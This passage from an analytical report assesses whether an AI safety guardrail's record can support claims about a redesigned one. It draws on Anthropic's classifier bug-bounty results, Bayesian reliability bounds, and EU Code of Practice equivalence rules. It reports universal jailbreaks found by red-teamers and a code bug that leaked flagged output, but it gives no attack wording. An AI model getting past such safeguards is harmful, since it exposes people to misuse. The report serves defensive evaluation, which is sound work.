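The systems rank differently by how long red-teamers needed to find vulnerabilities. The exchange classifier and the cascade have almost the same rate of vulnerabilities, but red-teamers found those in the cascade faster, in 33 hours on average. The only universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, while the four in the last-generation system took an average of 27 hours.

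The figures for compute use and refusals are much more reliable than the safety figures, because they come from a large amount of production traffic. The last-generation system refused 0.073% of production queries, the exchange classifier 0.038%, the cascade 0.036% and the final system 0.050%. Anthropic therefore has strong evidence that the final system uses less compute and refuses fewer queries than the last-generation one, and weaker evidence that it is safer.

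### What else changed between the tests

The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the last-generation filters to Claude Opus 4 with the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this probably makes little difference, because the 2025 paper showed that the strength of the whole system depends mostly on the strength of its classifiers.

The component results partly support this, since safety training lowered attack success only from 16% to 14% and the classifiers accounted for the rest of the reduction. But those results come from testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet on prompts that people had written to get past the prototype, so applying them to Opus 4 is also a projection from one system to another.

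A more capable model could also make the same gap in the filters more serious. Attacks that get past a filter often make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of attack on Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A stronger model might still give useful answers after a loss of that size. But a newer model might also refuse more requests by itself. Nobody can say which effect is larger without testing both models behind the same filter.

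For the cascade and the final system, the researchers also replaced four of the eight target questions. They gave red-teamers practice questions with marking guides, which improved the quality of submissions, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes would tend to make the newer systems look worse. But they also reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have made the newer systems look better by discouraging people from reporting an attack that answered only six of the eight.

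The query count depends partly on the filter. To exclude people using their access for other purposes, the researchers counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. With a filter that refuses fewer queries, fewer users might pass that threshold, which would lower the query count and raise the calculated rate of vulnerabilities.

The results also depended on who the attackers were. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found several. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this took substantial effort and automated tools. A capable attacker with a serious purpose might make the same effort and have similar tools.

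Red-teamers in the bounty programme spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak. The cascade had passed the same kind of test before the experts broke it, so this result does not show that the final system would withstand experts.

Some failures came from bugs in the surrounding code rather than from the classifiers. One report on the 2025 prototype seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers found that a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens of a reply after the output classifier had flagged it. Cunningham and colleagues also found during development and red-teaming that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the complete system. A redesign usually brings new code, so the system can become weaker even if the classifier is unchanged.

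### Projecting from each version to the next

This table compares the number of vulnerabilities red-teamers found in each new design with the number we would expect if it had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the design before it.

| New design | Projected from | Expected vulnerabilities | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | Last generation | 4.2 | 2 |
| Two-stage cascade | Exchange classifier | 5.0 | 5 |
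| Probe and classifier | Two-stage cascade | 1.7 | 1 |

The predictions are close to the results, and the second is almost exact. But the two vulnerabilities found in the exchange classifier are consistent with an expected number for the cascade anywhere from 0.6 to 18, so a result of 1 or 15 would not have been surprising either. The cascade's estimated rate matches the exchange classifier's, as Cunningham and colleagues write, but the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.16 to 10.

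The last prediction is just as hard to test. Red-teamers would have found at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time if the final system were no better than the cascade, and still about 14% of the time if it were twice as easy to break. Only a much larger test could distinguish these possibilities.

The sequence therefore gives some support to the modest projection that a new version of this safeguard will not be drastically easier to break than the previous one, but little support to a precise figure. Conditions here also favour projection, because one company built all the versions, trained them in similar ways to block the same types of harm, and judged attacks by a similar method. System B may have much less in common with System A than these versions have with each other, so its developer has weaker grounds for even the modest projection.

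None of the rates in this comparison measures a reduction from an unguarded baseline. At most, a developer could use them to argue that a new filter is no worse than the old one, but the intervals are too wide to establish this.

### Stronger models need stronger filters

In June 2026, Anthropic said that it had worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations to attack Claude Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch. It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and described the safeguards as substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model.

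The US government nevertheless used export controls to force the model offline that month, after Amazon reported a way around the safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, argued that older models could also find everything the bypass revealed. The dispute was partly about whether the result counted as a failure. When Anthropic made the model available again, it listed the cybersecurity harms that the classifiers are and are not meant to prevent, and proposed a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Such a scale is most useful if everyone agrees on it before the test.

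In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that this pause is separate from the company's six-week delay to the early training of its next model.

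The standard a filter must meet therefore depends on how capable the model is. A miss rate that is acceptable for a model that can offer little more than a textbook may be too high for one that can guide a beginner through an entire weapons project.

Anthropic had almost two years of published results on its filters when it announced the pause, and it still held back the new models until the filters improved.

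## How much credit an older system's record can earn

Nuclear engineers sometimes replace a reactor's shutdown system with a new one that should be better but has no record of its own. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how far the old system's record can support a claim about its replacement. The calculation uses the old system's probability of failure on demand, p, and the assessor's confidence, c, that the new system's probability is no higher. It assumes the new system does the same job in the same environment.

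The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, needs only beliefs that an assessor can defend, such as an 80% chance that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with the assessor's probability for every possible failure rate (the prior distribution) and updates these probabilities with test results, but few people can justify beliefs that detailed. The conservative version considers all the prior distributions that fit the assessor's beliefs and takes the worst conclusion that any of them gives.

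### The bound before any tests

Suppose the assessor knows p exactly. With probability c, System B fails no more often than System A, so its failure rate is at most p. With probability 1 − c, B is worse than A. Nothing in the stated beliefs limits how much worse, so in the worst case B fails every time. B's expected failure rate is therefore at most:

c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p) × c

For System A, each attempt to obtain harmful behaviour is a demand and each harmful outcome is a failure, so p is the 4% residual risk. If the developer is 90% confident that B is no worse, the bound is 1 − 0.96 × 0.9 = 13.6%. A's failure rate contributes 3.6 percentage points of this, and the developer's doubt contributes the other 10.

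| Confidence that B is no worse | Bound if A fails 4% of the time | Bound if A fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 50.1% |
| 80% | 23.2% | 20.1% |
| 90% | 13.6% | 10.1% |
| 99% | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 4% | 0.1% |

Making A forty times as reliable lowers the bound only from 13.6% to 10.1% if c stays at 90%. Raising c from 90% to 99% lowers the bound much more. A long and excellent record for A therefore helps little by itself, because it reduces p but not the doubt about B.

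A developer who projects a 7% residual risk for B from a 70% baseline can't claim that B as a whole is no worse than A, because A's residual risk was 4%. The developer would have to claim instead that B's guardrail misses no more than A's, which missed 10%. If the developer is 90% confident of this, the new guardrail's expected miss rate is at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. From a 70% baseline, that leaves a residual risk of up to 13.3%, nearly twice the projected 7%, which would be the bound only if the developer were certain of the claim.

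Usually the assessor doesn't know p exactly either. If A's failure rate is higher than p with probability α, the assessor can be sure only that there is a probability of at least c − α that A's rate is no higher than p and B is no worse than A, because the two doubts may not overlap. The bound then becomes 1 − (c − α) × (1 − p), if c is greater than α. With 99% confidence that A fails at most 0.1% of the time and 90% confidence that B is no worse, the bound is 1 − 0.89 × 0.999, or 11.1%.

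### Adding tests of the new system

A few successful tests of B greatly lower this bound. The table shows Littlewood and colleagues' worst-case expected failure rate after B passes every test, again assuming 99% confidence that A fails at most 0.1% of the time.

| Tests passed by B | 90% confident B is no worse | 99% confident | 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
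| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

The first ten tests help so much because the 11.1% bound came almost entirely from the possibility that B always fails, which a single success rules out. After ten successes, the most damaging remaining possibility is a failure rate of about 9.6%, and a system with that rate would pass ten tests in a row only 37% of the time.

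These bounds apply only if B passes every test, a condition that suits a shutdown system much better than a guardrail. If B failed 4% of the time, as A does, it would have less than a 2% chance of getting through 100 random attempts without a harmful outcome.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend the method to tests of a single system that include failures. They find that the assessor then has to give probabilities for more ranges of failure rates before testing. With only two ranges, one failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however many successes there were. The failure rules out a perfect system, which was the worst case within the lower range, and the worst case within the upper range is a system that almost always fails. With three ranges, the guaranteed chance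 can recover after a failure.

Recovering from a failure can take a lot of testing. In one example, the assessor wants a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, the software has to pass 4,602 tests without a failure, or take 9,229 tests in total if it fails one. With a conservative prior that agrees with the uniform one on only three ranges, it needs 46,861 tests without a failure, or 52,320 in total if it fails one.

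### Why the bound stops falling

In the table for B, even 10,000 successes do not lower the bound below 0.1%, because the method always uses the worst case that the stated beliefs allow. "No worse than A" allows B to be exactly as good as A, and "at most 0.1%" allows exactly 0.1%, so more successes would not lower the bound below 0.1% either.

The bound on B's failure rate can be absurdly high. If the developer knows that A fails 4% of the time and B then handles 1,000 random attempts safely, the bound stays at 4%, even though B almost certainly fails far less often.

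To remove the floor, the assessor has to give a probability that A is much better than p. Littlewood and colleagues consider an assessor who gives some probability that A is perfect, meaning it has no faults that could make it fail. If A is perfect and B is no worse than A, then B must be perfect too. The next table uses the earlier beliefs, including 90% confidence that B is no worse than A, and adds a probability that A is perfect.

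| Tests passed by B | No belief about perfection | 50% chance that A is perfect | 95% chance that A is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.47% | 0.42% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.036% | 0.006% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.0037% | 0.0006% |

This argument works only if the chance that A is perfect is greater than the chance that B is worse than A. Otherwise, B could be worse in every case where A is perfect. If A has a 50% chance of being perfect and B has a 10% chance of being worse, there is at least a 40% chance that both systems are perfect.

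An assessor may have good reason to think that a simple shutdown system contains no faults, but System A's guardrail is known to have them, since it missed 4 of 40 harmful attempts. A's developer would have to lower the floor by describing the distribution of A's possible failure rates. The floor is then the value that A's failure rate has a 1 − c chance of falling below. In an example where A's expected failure rate is 0.1% and c is 90%, the floor is about 0.01%.

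### A prior that looks cautious

Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is optimistic to use the distribution for A's failure rate as the prior for B and update it with B's test results, even if B is certain to be no worse than A. A developer with that certainty might think this method cautious because it treats the two systems as equally good.

For example, suppose A's failure rate is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. If the developer gives B the same prior and B passes 50 tests, B's expected failure rate falls to 0.15%, because a system that fails 10% of the time would almost never pass all 50. The tests therefore nearly rule out the 10% rate.

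Now suppose that B fails 2% of the time in the case where A fails 10% of the time, and otherwise matches A. B is never worse than A and may be much better, but an improved system can have rarer faults, which are harder to find. A system with a 2% failure rate passes 50 tests 36% of the time, so passing them is much weaker evidence against a 2% failure rate than against a 10% one. After 50 successes, B's expected failure rate is 0.63%, four times the supposedly cautious estimate.

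The gap grows with more testing. In one of the paper's examples, A's expected failure rate is again 0.1% and the assessor is certain that B is no worse. After B passes 100,000 tests, its worst-case expected failure rate is 0.0026%. Using A's distribution as B's prior gives 0.0009%, about a third of that.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the prior giving the highest expected failure rate differs from the one giving the lowest confidence that the rate is below a limit. An assessor who finds the worst-case prior for one question and reuses it for the other will get an answer that is too optimistic.

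### The case for giving credit

The simplest alternative is to ignore A's record. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 comes close to this, since it accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think this may reasonably be considered too strict. Small changes can make a system drastically less reliable, but they rarely do, so the old record remains somewhat relevant. Discarding it matters most when the required failure rate is so low that nobody could test the new system long enough to confirm it.

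They give six examples of evidence that could justify confidence in an improvement. The last column of this table adds a comparable situation for a guardrail.

| Reason to expect no decline | Why some doubt remains | Comparable case for a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers built B with better methods | A good process can still produce a bad system, and A may have been unusually good | A new guardrail trained on better data |
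| B is A with known defects removed | Fixes sometimes introduce new faults | Retraining on attacks that got through |
| B is A plus an independent monitor that can act by itself | Adding safety equipment occasionally reduces safety | A second guardrail that can only block |
| A's record comes from tests with more of the inputs that strain the hardware | The test software may have errors, or the wrong inputs may have been chosen | A test with unusually long prompts, for a guardrail that can read only limited text |
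| A's record comes from tests with more of the inputs that tend to expose software faults | Experience with other systems supports this only on average | A test with extra disguised requests |
| A widely used product moves to an easier environment | It could still turn out to be much less reliable there | A public chatbot's guardrail moved to an office tool |

Adding an independent monitor to A gives the best reason to believe that B is at least as safe as A, because this follows from the design. If the monitor can only add protection, B fails only when A would have failed and the monitor also misses the problem, so B's failure rate can't exceed A's, whatever A's rate is. For an AI system, this requires the developer to keep the whole of A and the mix of attempts to stay the same. The Therac-25 would not have met the first condition, because its manufacturer replaced hardware interlocks with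 software checks.

Usually the only reason to credit a new safety architecture with an older system's record is that its developer has learned to build better systems. That is evidence about the developer's systems in general, and the new one could be an exception.

If the guardrail and the underlying model both change, the developer needs to believe that the new guardrail would miss no more than the old one on the old model's outputs, and that the new model's outputs are no harder for the new guardrail to judge. If the developer is 90% confident in each, its confidence in both could be as low as 80%, because the doubts may not overlap. The bound on the guardrail's expected miss rate then rises from 19% to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, and B's residual risk from a 70% baseline rises from 13.3% to 19.6%.

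Littlewood and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to an environment that seems no more demanding. They cite the guidance unit that engineers moved from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5 as a case where that impression was wrong.

### When more miles earn less credit

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that its cars' rate is no higher. Before road testing, the company is 90% confident that version A's rate is at most one hundredth of the human rate. Version A then needs to drive about 69 million miles without a fatality to reach 95% confidence.

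After version A has driven its 69 million miles, the company updates the car to version B. The table shows how many miles B has to drive without a fatality to support the same claim.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Miles that B needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required. If the company is 80% confident that B is at least as safe as A, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, even with credit for A's record. A needed fewer miles because the company was 90% confident in its safety before it drove anywhere. Engineers had perhaps verified a simple backup system. For B, the company has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than A. If engineers can verify B's backup system too, the company should say so and use the resulting confidence in B's safety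 directly.

In a similar example, Salako and colleagues assume 95% confidence that B is no worse than A. Miles driven by A without a fatality then raise confidence in B only up to about 529 million miles, after which every additional mile lowers it.

This happens because the stated beliefs allow the strange possibility that A is almost perfectly safe and B is just bad enough to miss the target. The longer A goes without a fatality, the more likely it is to be almost perfect, and the more weight this possibility gets compared with the others. Salako and colleagues acknowledge that experience doesn't support such a belief, but nothing the assessor has said excludes it. An assessor who gets a result like this should look for evidence that was left out, such as a reason to think that B is likely to be no worse than A even if A is extremely good. An independent monitor provides that reason, but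 better development methods may not, because an exceptionally good A is hard to match.

### The same car in a new season

An extension from August 2026, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao), covers the case where only the driving conditions change. Its example is a car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The paper measures the car's record in scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events. In winter, 14% of scenarios are adverse, with hazards such as rain or poor visibility, compared with 9% in summer. The paper gives this lower share as the reason for being 90% confident that the car fails no more often in summer.

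They also assume 80% confidence, for each season separately, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. They want to support the claim that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, they report a worst-case confidence in that claim of 84.4% with no winter record and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. In their example, those winter scenarios add about as much confidence as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would.

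These confidence figures seem too high for a worst case. The following set of beliefs meets all the stated conditions:

| Probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0% | just above 0.1% |
| 10% | just above 0.1% | just above 0.1% |
| 10% | 100% | 0.01% |

After 200 clean summer scenarios, these beliefs give 82.7% confidence with no winter record and 84.7% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. The true worst case can't be higher than this. The winter record adds about 2 percentage points here, compared with the 5.5 reported.

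The example is also an easier case than System B, because the car stays the same and anyone can check the weather statistics behind the 90%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system, such as software updates, for future work.

### Discounting the old data

Statisticians have other ways to give an old record partial credit. A power prior counts each old observation as a fraction of a new one. Suppose A produced 4 harmful outcomes in 100 attempts, and the developer gives A's data a weight of 0.2. They then count as 0.8 harmful outcomes in 20 attempts. If B produces 5 harmful outcomes in 50 attempts of its own, the estimate for B depends on the weight as follows, starting from a uniform prior:

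| Weight on A's data | Calculation | Estimated failure rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1 + 5) ÷ (2 + 50) | 11.5% |
| 0.2 | (1 + 0.8 + 5) ÷ (2 + 20 + 50) | 9.4% |
| 1 | (1 + 4 + 5) ÷ (2 + 100 + 50) | 6.6% |

Discounting A's data is simple and works with failures as well as successes. But someone has to choose the weight, and A's data can't show how relevant they are to B. Discounting also has the same effect as a smaller test of A. It makes the estimate for B less certain, but A's data still pull it towards A's failure rate. A redesign could give B a completely different rate, and conservative Bayesian inference accounts for this by allowing B to be very bad with probability 1 − c.

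A hierarchical model can estimate from the data how much credit to give an older system's record. It treats the failure rates of similar systems as draws from a common distribution and uses the older systems' records to estimate how widely those rates vary. If the rates vary little, the old records count heavily in the estimate for the next system. Nuclear engineers have used such models to combine records from similar equipment.

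Littlewood and colleagues object that the assessor still has to specify a prior, now for the distribution that the systems share. They also object that the systems have to be similar enough to share a distribution, which is hard to show for software.

A hierarchical model also needs several older systems, because the variation between systems can't be estimated from just one. Even four may not be enough. If the overall success rates of Mitra's evolved attacks on the four Gemma generations came from a single normal distribution, a crude 95% prediction interval for a fifth generation would run from 0% to about 53%.

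### Demands that someone chooses

All the test-based bounds for B assume that demands arrive at random, results are independent, and the chance of failure stays the same. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) stresses that this assumption may be false. Engineers often justify it by saying that demands are rare and that the software and its surroundings return to the same state between demands.

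That may be reasonable for a reactor, where overheating does not depend on which sensor readings the software handles badly. But attackers look for inputs that a guardrail handles badly. Suppose B fails on one in 10,000 randomly chosen attempts. It has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests, and the resulting estimate of its average failure rate may be accurate. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can share it and keep using it, which brings B's failure rate for that attacker close to 100%.

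A bound on the average failure rate, however conservative, does not bound the risk if people can choose their attempts. Anthropic's classifiers had a low average failure rate in the automated test, but a participant in the public challenge still found a universal jailbreak.

A developer could instead give each attacker a fixed amount of time and count each attacker as one demand, which the system fails if that person gets through. Results from different people are closer to independent than results from one person's repeated attempts. However, the developer would have at most hundreds of demands rather than hundreds of thousands, and results from people who share their methods would still not be independent.

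A record from ordinary use can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes, much as a guardrail allows or blocks a reply. They calculate that if the assessor has some doubt that the results are independent, the worst-case confidence first rises and then falls towards zero as the monitor handles more cases without an error. A long run of successes may only mean that conditions have stayed easy. Months of error-free guardrail logs could likewise mean that few capable attackers have tried.

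The same study shows that it matters whether a logged error was a missed danger or a needless intervention. If the log records only that an error occurred, a seemingly cautious analysis may indicate that a moderate number of further successes will restore 95% confidence. When Salako and Muhammad distinguish the two kinds of error, the number needed can be about a thousand times higher, and under their weakest assumptions no number is enough. A developer who wants credit for A's record should therefore keep missed harms and false alarms separate. Salako and Muhammad also limit their results to the periods between major software updates, so a new architecture would need an additional argument.

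### Where the confidence would come from

The biggest practical problem is choosing c. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where an assessor has stated this confidence as a number, although engineers often argue informally that a new system is no worse. They chose the values in their examples arbitrarily. For bug fixes, which are more likely to help than to hurt, they suggest 50% as a cautious value. With c at 50%, the bound for System B before testing is 52%, which is higher than System A's baseline without any guardrail.

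Salako and colleagues recommend basing the value on how often similar changes have made systems worse. AI has little such history. The attack success rate fell in two of the three transitions between Gemma generations and rose in the other. The rule of succession, a standard estimate, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases. It gives (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 60%, and a bound of 42.4% for B.

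The three transitions between Anthropic's classifier designs are hard to count as evidence, because red-teamers found too few vulnerabilities to show which designs were better.

By the same rule, a developer would need eight transitions without a decline to justify 90% confidence, and 98 to justify 99%. The transitions would have to involve similar changes, with the old and new systems tested in the same way, and the developer would have to count redesigns that it abandoned or never published.

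For a failure rate of around 4%, it is much easier to test B directly. If B handles 74 randomly chosen attempts without a harmful outcome, the developer can be 95% confident, in the usual statistical sense, that its failure rate on such attempts is below 4%. This requires no assumptions about A. A's record would be most valuable for rare catastrophes, where direct testing would take too long, but a small error in c also matters most in those cases.

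## When rules let a new system rely on an older one

Regulators write a list of conditions, and a new system that meets them can often skip some of the usual tests. They seldom ask the developer to put a number on its confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. The European Union has had a list of conditions for advanced AI models since July 2025. Similar lists for industrial equipment, French railways and American medical devices are much older.

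### Safe reference models in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, because these models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out one way to meet those duties. Every developer that follows the chapter has to assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people.

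Appendix 2 of the chapter lets a developer compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The developer does this separately for each risk, so a new model might rely on the reference for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. A reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body for these models) has received the report.
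- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A model released in June 2025 can therefore serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. Some such exception was probably unavoidable, since no model could have completed the assessment before it existed. But Appendix 2 sets no date after which these older models stop qualifying.

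### Three tests of similarity

For a given risk, the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three tests:

- **Risk scenarios.** The developer has looked for ways in which the new model could cause the harm and foresees none that differs materially from the reference model's.
- **Benchmarks.** The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
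- **Known differences.** The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, behaviour, available tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

Low scores are good here because the benchmarks mainly measure what a model can do. A model with less knowledge of virology is less useful to someone trying to make a pathogen.

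The developer also has to leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The Code gives no figure for this margin, although its width matters. Suppose the reference model's true accuracy on a 200-question benchmark is 60% and the new model's is 65%. If the two results are independent, the new model will still score no higher than the reference about one time in six.

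A reference model can lose its status, for example after a serious incident. The new model then immediately loses its supporting evidence, but the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped for the new model. Appendix 2 doesn't require the developer to withdraw the new model during that time, although the Code's general rule that risks must be acceptable still applies.

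### What the new model can skip

A model that passes the three tests is exempt from the Code's requirement that independent outside experts evaluate it in addition to the developer. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes that requirement as a response to long-standing concerns about companies judging their own safety.

The developer also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer is likewise exempt from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "similarly safe or safer" status among the reasons for not updating a model's report at its six-monthly review.

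The developer still has to run its own evaluations, including tests of how well the safeguards withstand attack, and explain to the AI Office why both models meet the criteria. A projection from an older system therefore can't replace all testing under the Code. But there is no longer an outside check on the developer's judgement that the two models are similar.

### System B under the three tests

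Suppose System A's model qualifies as a safe reference for chemical weapons, and System B's developer wants the exemption. The Code applies to models, not whole systems, but developers have to consider the foreseeable system around a model because that system can change how well the safeguards work.

| Test | What the developer knows about B | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | Images, tools or longer prompts would give attackers new routes | B passes only if it adds nothing of this kind |
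| Benchmarks | Developers usually adopt a new architecture to gain capability | B fails if the gain is more than minor |
| Known differences | Without a guardrail, harm follows 70% of attempts on B and 40% on A | B fails unless its guardrail makes up for this |

The developer projects 7% for B, compared with 4% for A, which indicates that the guardrail will not make up for it. So even if the projection is exactly right, it is an argument against the exemption. To match A, B's guardrail could miss only 4 of every 70 harmful outputs, a reduction of just over 94%.

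The case is harder to decide if B's baseline is also 40%. The developer could then cite a projected residual risk of 4% and state that it knows of no difference that would raise the risk. This wording favours a developer that has done little testing, because an untested guardrail has no known weaknesses. The safety margin should count against such a developer, but the developer also sets the margin.

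A smaller, cheaper version of A's model, with the same guardrail and no new tools, would be much more likely to qualify. The exemption makes the most sense for releases like that.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The Code is voluntary, but companies that did not sign it must still comply with the AI Act by other means. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission confirms that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, however. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

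The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that it can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests covered independent external evaluations, and that a developer who ignores a request or gives misleading answers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover. A developer that has claimed the exemption may therefore have to justify it to the AI Office.

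In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An incident could give the Office reasonable grounds to reject a model as a safe reference, which would affect every later model that relies on it.

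The AI Office can also test a model itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on how developers must provide access and how the Commission appoints independent experts. The office probably can't check many claims this way, because its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

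Uuk also describes an open letter in which The Future Society, two other organisations and several researchers urge the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The criticism fits Appendix 2 well, because the developer chooses the reference model, selects the benchmarks and decides which differences matter.

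### Stricter rules for machines and railways

Under IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety equipment, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. This evidence, called "proven in use", must also come from periods when operators would have detected and reported every failure.

System B does not qualify because its design is new. Even if the developer moved A's guardrail unchanged to another product, it would have trouble meeting the reporting condition, because logs usually don't show when a guardrail has missed a harmful reply.

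French railway engineers work under a rule called *globalement au moins équivalent*, or "globally at least equivalent". A new or modified system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. "Globally" means engineers can accept more risk in one part of the system if they remove at least as much elsewhere. By this standard, B could have a less cautious model than A if a better guardrail kept B's residual risk at 4% or below.

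The French rule requires engineers to show that a new system is at least as safe as the old one, while the EU Code treats similarity to an old model as a reason to require less evidence about the new one. B's developer would have to do more under the French rule, because they would have to show that B is at least as safe as A.

An overall comparison can still hide a shift towards more severe harm. The EU Code avoids the worst of this problem by treating each systemic risk separately.

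### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

In the United States, a manufacturer can bring many medical devices to market without a clinical trial by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This route is called 510(k), after a section of US law. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain of equivalence claims behind the ASR XL, part of a hip system that its manufacturer, DePuy, had recalled. The chain included 95 different devices.

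An artificial hip has a ball that turns inside a cup. The ASR XL had a large metal ball and a solid metal cup. An earlier device, the Metasul, also had metal surfaces, but its cup contained a layer of plastic and its balls were at most 32 millimetres wide. Some of the ASR XL manufacturer's precedents for the large balls were devices for partial hip replacement, in which the ball moves against the patient's own cartilage instead of a metal cup.

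Each feature of the ASR XL therefore resembled something in an earlier device, but it was impossible to tell from those devices how a large metal ball would wear against a solid metal cup. Ardaugh and colleagues conclude that the process cleared a device that nobody had shown to be safe and effective. Tracing these comparisons back to older devices does not necessarily lead to better evidence. Ardaugh and colleagues point out that many of the older devices had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness either, and that some were no longer in use because they had performed poorly.

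Kim, writing for the University of California, reports that patients with metal-on-metal hip implants often needed repair surgery at four or more times the rate of patients with traditional ones.

Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem. A simple calculation supports them. If 3% of patients with traditional hips needed repair surgery within five years, compared with 12% of those with the new implant, a trial with about 130 patients in each group would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the manufacturer would have had to wait five years for the result, and so would any patients a better implant could have helped.

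The EU Code offers some protection against this kind of argument. The ASR XL's manufacturer could cite one device for the cup and another for the ball, but under Appendix 2, a developer compares a new model with a single reference for each risk. B's developer therefore could not cite one older system for the model and another for the guardrail, then claim that the untested combination was similar to both.

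### The case for relying on an older system

Equivalence rules save time and money, much of which would otherwise be wasted. The Code recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Without equivalence rules, a developer that released a small update every month would keep outside experts busy almost continuously with models that barely differ. Those experts are scarce and would learn more from evaluating a new architecture.

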